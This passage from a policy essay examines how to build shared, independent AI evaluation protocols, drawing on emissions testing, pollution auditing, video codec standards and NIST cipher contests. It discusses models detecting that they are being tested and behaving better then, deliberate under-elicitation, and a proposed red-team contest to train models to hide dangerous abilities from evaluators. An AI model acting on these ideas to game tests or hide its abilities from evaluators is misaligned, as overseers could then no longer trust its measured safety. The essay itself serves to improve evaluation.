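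Regulators have the most direct influence, since they can make a test a condition of sale. They could also make testing less expensive for developers by recognising one another's tests. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can rely on a single audit of a manufacturer. If five governments each required their own $2 million AI test, a developer would save $8 million by taking one that all five accepted. Mutual recognition would give developers some of the incentive that codec makers had, because every developer would gain from a single test even if they disagreed about which one. But governments would have to recognise only tests of similar strictness. Roberts and Ziosi warn that overlapping rules let companies choose whichever are most convenient.

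Together, these pressures could probably get developers to agree on a common procedure and report, which save them money. Agreeing on a common threshold for stopping a release is harder, because a developer loses money whenever it has to hold a release back.

### Who pays the tester

A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through an industry fee and assign them to audits neutrally. According to the memo, AI safety claims now rely entirely on tests run by developers or by testers they selected. This overlooks government bodies such as UK AISI, although they also often depend on a developer for early access.

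An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of 473 factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

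The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. A second team could also measure a chimney again to check the first result, whereas a second AI evaluator may get a different score even if neither evaluator did anything wrong. Another weakness of the proposed American fee is that it is optional, so the developers with most to fear from an audit could decline to pay unless buyers or regulators insisted on one.

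Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would solve the problem of access, which a clearinghouse might not, but the evaluators' independence would remain in question unless somebody other than Anthropic selected them.

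### When the product can recognise the test

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported emissions they had measured while driving diesel cars on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, although the model had passed the official laboratory test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software that recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and switched on the full emission controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

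Manufacturers also exploited emissions tests without breaking the law, for instance by choosing favourable tyres. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the road tests, found that in 2001 new European cars emitted about 9 per cent more carbon dioxide in real use than in official tests, and that by 2015 the gap was about 42 per cent. Car makers have also designed crash protection around the details of a test. In 2012, an American institute funded by insurers began crashing the driver's front corner of cars into a barrier, and manufacturers strengthened that corner. In 2016, the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did equally well.

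Codec makers could tune their codecs to the tests too. The H.264 encoder x264 has a setting that maximises PSNR by switching off adjustments meant to make video look better to viewers. But a video clip is the same whether or not anyone is judging the result, and the viewing tests showed when a high PSNR was misleading.

An AI developer that knows a test in advance can prepare its model to score higher or lower. It can train the model to refuse the kinds of request in a safety test, while the model still answers similar requests that are worded differently. If a high score would bring restrictions, the developer can make little effort to elicit the model's full abilities. The model can also react to the test without any instruction from its developer. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos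 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Considering the possibility is not the same as behaving differently because of it. But if a model does behave better when it suspects a test, the result can be badly wrong. In this invented example, a model breaks its rules in 1 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs, the measured rate is

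0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.36 per cent.

If it suspects a test in only 5 per cent of real uses, the rate there is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.55 per cent,

or seven times as high. More runs would make the first figure more precise but no closer to the second. Testers could look only at the runs without suspicion, but 1,000 runs would contain about 40 of them, and those might be unusual in other ways.

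A shared protocol could make this problem worse. If every laboratory uses the same starting message, tools and type of network, a model can learn to recognise them, just as Volkswagen's software recognised the official driving pattern. The protocol would have to vary these details while keeping the difficulty the same, and each variation makes scores a little harder to compare.

European regulators responded to the Volkswagen emissions scandal by adding tests on real roads. The equivalent for AI would be to examine records of ordinary use, or to test a product through accounts that the developer cannot identify. This could work well for habits such as cheating on tasks, which appear in everyday work. It would reveal much less about dangerous abilities, because few ordinary users ask a model to break into a power company. The authorities could also punish Volkswagen for fraud because its engineers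 wrote the cheating software. An AI developer may not have committed fraud if its model learned to behave better when tested as a side effect of training.

### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't depend on how the model behaves in a test (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers could then adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

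A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks.

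Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. It misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

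| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, explains the other two objections. A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as strong, and so avoid the limit with almost no drawback. A limit on pretraining would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that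 developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

The objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which included other measurements. Kaplan's own list consists of a capability score after full training, a test of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Each has problems. A capability score, for example, depends on how hard the developer tries to elicit the model's capabilities.

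No one can yet compare the two companies' figures, because each company measures loss on its own text and in its own units. Even on the same text, perplexity depends on how a model divides the text into tokens (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Suppose two models predict a passage of 100 characters equally well, each needing 50 bits to encode it. If one divides the passage into 25 tokens, it needs 2 bits per token, and its perplexity is 2² = 4. If the other uses 20 tokens, it needs 2.5 bits per token, and its perplexity is 2²·⁵, or about 5.7. Dividing the 50 bits by characters instead of tokens gives both models 0.5 bits per character. The developers would still need a common text that none of them had trained on, so somebody independent would have to keep it secret.

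The H.261 members began with common clips, and a common text would be an easy first experiment for AI developers, though neither company appears to have announced one. The exchange is still encouraging, because two competitors published closely guarded figures within two weeks, and Pachocki acknowledged that this helped OpenAI's rivals. It is much weaker evidence that they would accept a limit. Their figures can't be compared, so neither company can tell which would reach a given limit first, and the disagreement may become serious once they can.

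### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Members of the codec groups could examine one another's clips, programs and results. But AI evaluators have to withhold some tasks because those tasks could teach people to do harm, and some evidence because it would help competitors.

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. However, after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone relying on the public version would have had no way to tell that they were overestimating the monitoring.

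The next month, METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of its findings depended on evidence it was not allowed to show.

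That right should be part of any shared protocol, because it lets readers see how much they are taking on trust. A second opinion would still be needed. As in MPEG's core experiments, a committee could have two auditors study the same confidential evidence separately. If they reached different conclusions, the public would learn of an important disagreement without seeing any of the evidence.

### Slow committees and fast models

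H.261 took about five years, and so did H.264 from the call for proposals to approval. The wait was worthwhile because a video format can remain useful for decades. But Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees considered ISO's procedures too slow for the newest AI methods. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that the formal bodies standardise established practices and leave detailed testing methods to faster organisations, such as government institutes and industry consortia.

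Measurements can become outdated even faster than tasks. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were basing their AI laws on the assumption that models would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to Faisal, Anthropic has disclosed that it used fewer than that to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced. If a committee took five years to agree on such a threshold, the threshold would probably no longer be useful by then.

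### Capture, competition law and absent developers

Standards tend to be written by the people with the most time to work on them. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees compared experts paid by large technology companies to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five hours. Others said that large companies place experts on several national committees, which matters because each country has one vote in ISO and IEC. Small companies and poorer countries have little influence. The interviewees also described several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, as largely absent from standards work. This may be changing, since OpenAI now takes part in SC 42.

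Established developers could distort a protocol by making it so easy that everyone passes, or so expensive that only they can afford it. A $5 million test is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but may be more than a new one can afford. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is open to suspicion of both, since its three founders would write rules for themselves and their competitors. Stan reports that Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI.

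Competition law offers some protection against companies packing a standards vote with recruits. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that published the national electrical code and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel makers' actions from antitrust law.

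The same laws may worry developers who want to cooperate for good reasons, because an agreement to delay products can look like a cartel. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The Commission did not object to some of their other cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By analogy, a common test with a minimum standard is fairly safe if developers can still do better, while a private agreement on when to release models is riskier. Pachocki's version, in which each company adopts the limits individually, may carry less risk, but developers would be wise to get a government's approval first.

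Chinese developers are missing from much of this work. No Chinese body belongs to the International Network, and American companies are behind the planned authority. China does take part in the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. But a protocol that binds only American companies puts them in the worst cell of the second table, where they test strictly and a rival does not, and this gives them an argument for weakening the protocol.

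Testers do not always need a developer's agreement. UK AISI and CAISI could test Kimi K3 because anyone can download it. A shared protocol could therefore produce comparable scores for Chinese models whose files are public, even if their developers took no part, but it could not make those developers act on the results.

### Learning from attacks on ciphers

NIST's way of choosing encryption methods suits an adversarial problem better than the codec contests do. NIST invites designs from anyone, publishes them and encourages outsiders to break them. When it sought a new cipher in 1997, it received 15 candidates that met its requirements. Cryptographers found a weakness in one, MAGENTA, during the conference where its designers presented it. NIST made its choice in 2000, after other candidates had survived two years of attacks.

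HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was a candidate in a later NIST contest for methods that can resist quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one researcher working with its Claude Mythos Preview model had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. If a method is designed to need 2¹²⁸ steps to break, halving its strength reduces that to about 2⁶⁴, or 18 billion billion times fewer. The work took 60 hours of the model's time and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone depended on it.

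A committee could attack candidate evaluation protocols in the same way. It could give outside teams a freely available model known to be good at hacking and challenge them to train it to hide this ability. Evaluators who did not know which models the teams had altered would then apply each protocol. If an altered model got a low score and the evaluators did not notice that it was hiding its ability, the team would have broken the protocol. Other teams could look for ways to pass tasks without solving them, or for signs a model could use to detect that it is being tested. The committee could pay for each success, which would make reporting faults more profitable than staying quiet about them.

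Cryptographers also hold that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. An evaluation protocol should meet the same standard, because one that works only while developers don't know its methods will not work for long. The scoring tasks would be the key, and everything else could be public.

This method may work less well for AI evaluations than for cryptography, where experts can usually agree on whether an attack succeeds because they can check the mathematics. A protocol that catches deliberately altered models might still miss one that learned to hide its abilities in some other way. As HAWK shows, two years without a successful attack also prove little when attackers' tools are improving quickly, so the contest would have to continue after the committee made its choice.

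NIST's contests also don't help with the incentive problem. NIST can set the encryption standards for American federal agencies, and suppliers that want to sell to those agencies have to follow them. An evaluation committee without such power might find the protocol that is hardest to cheat, but that is the protocol developers with something to hide would least want to adopt.
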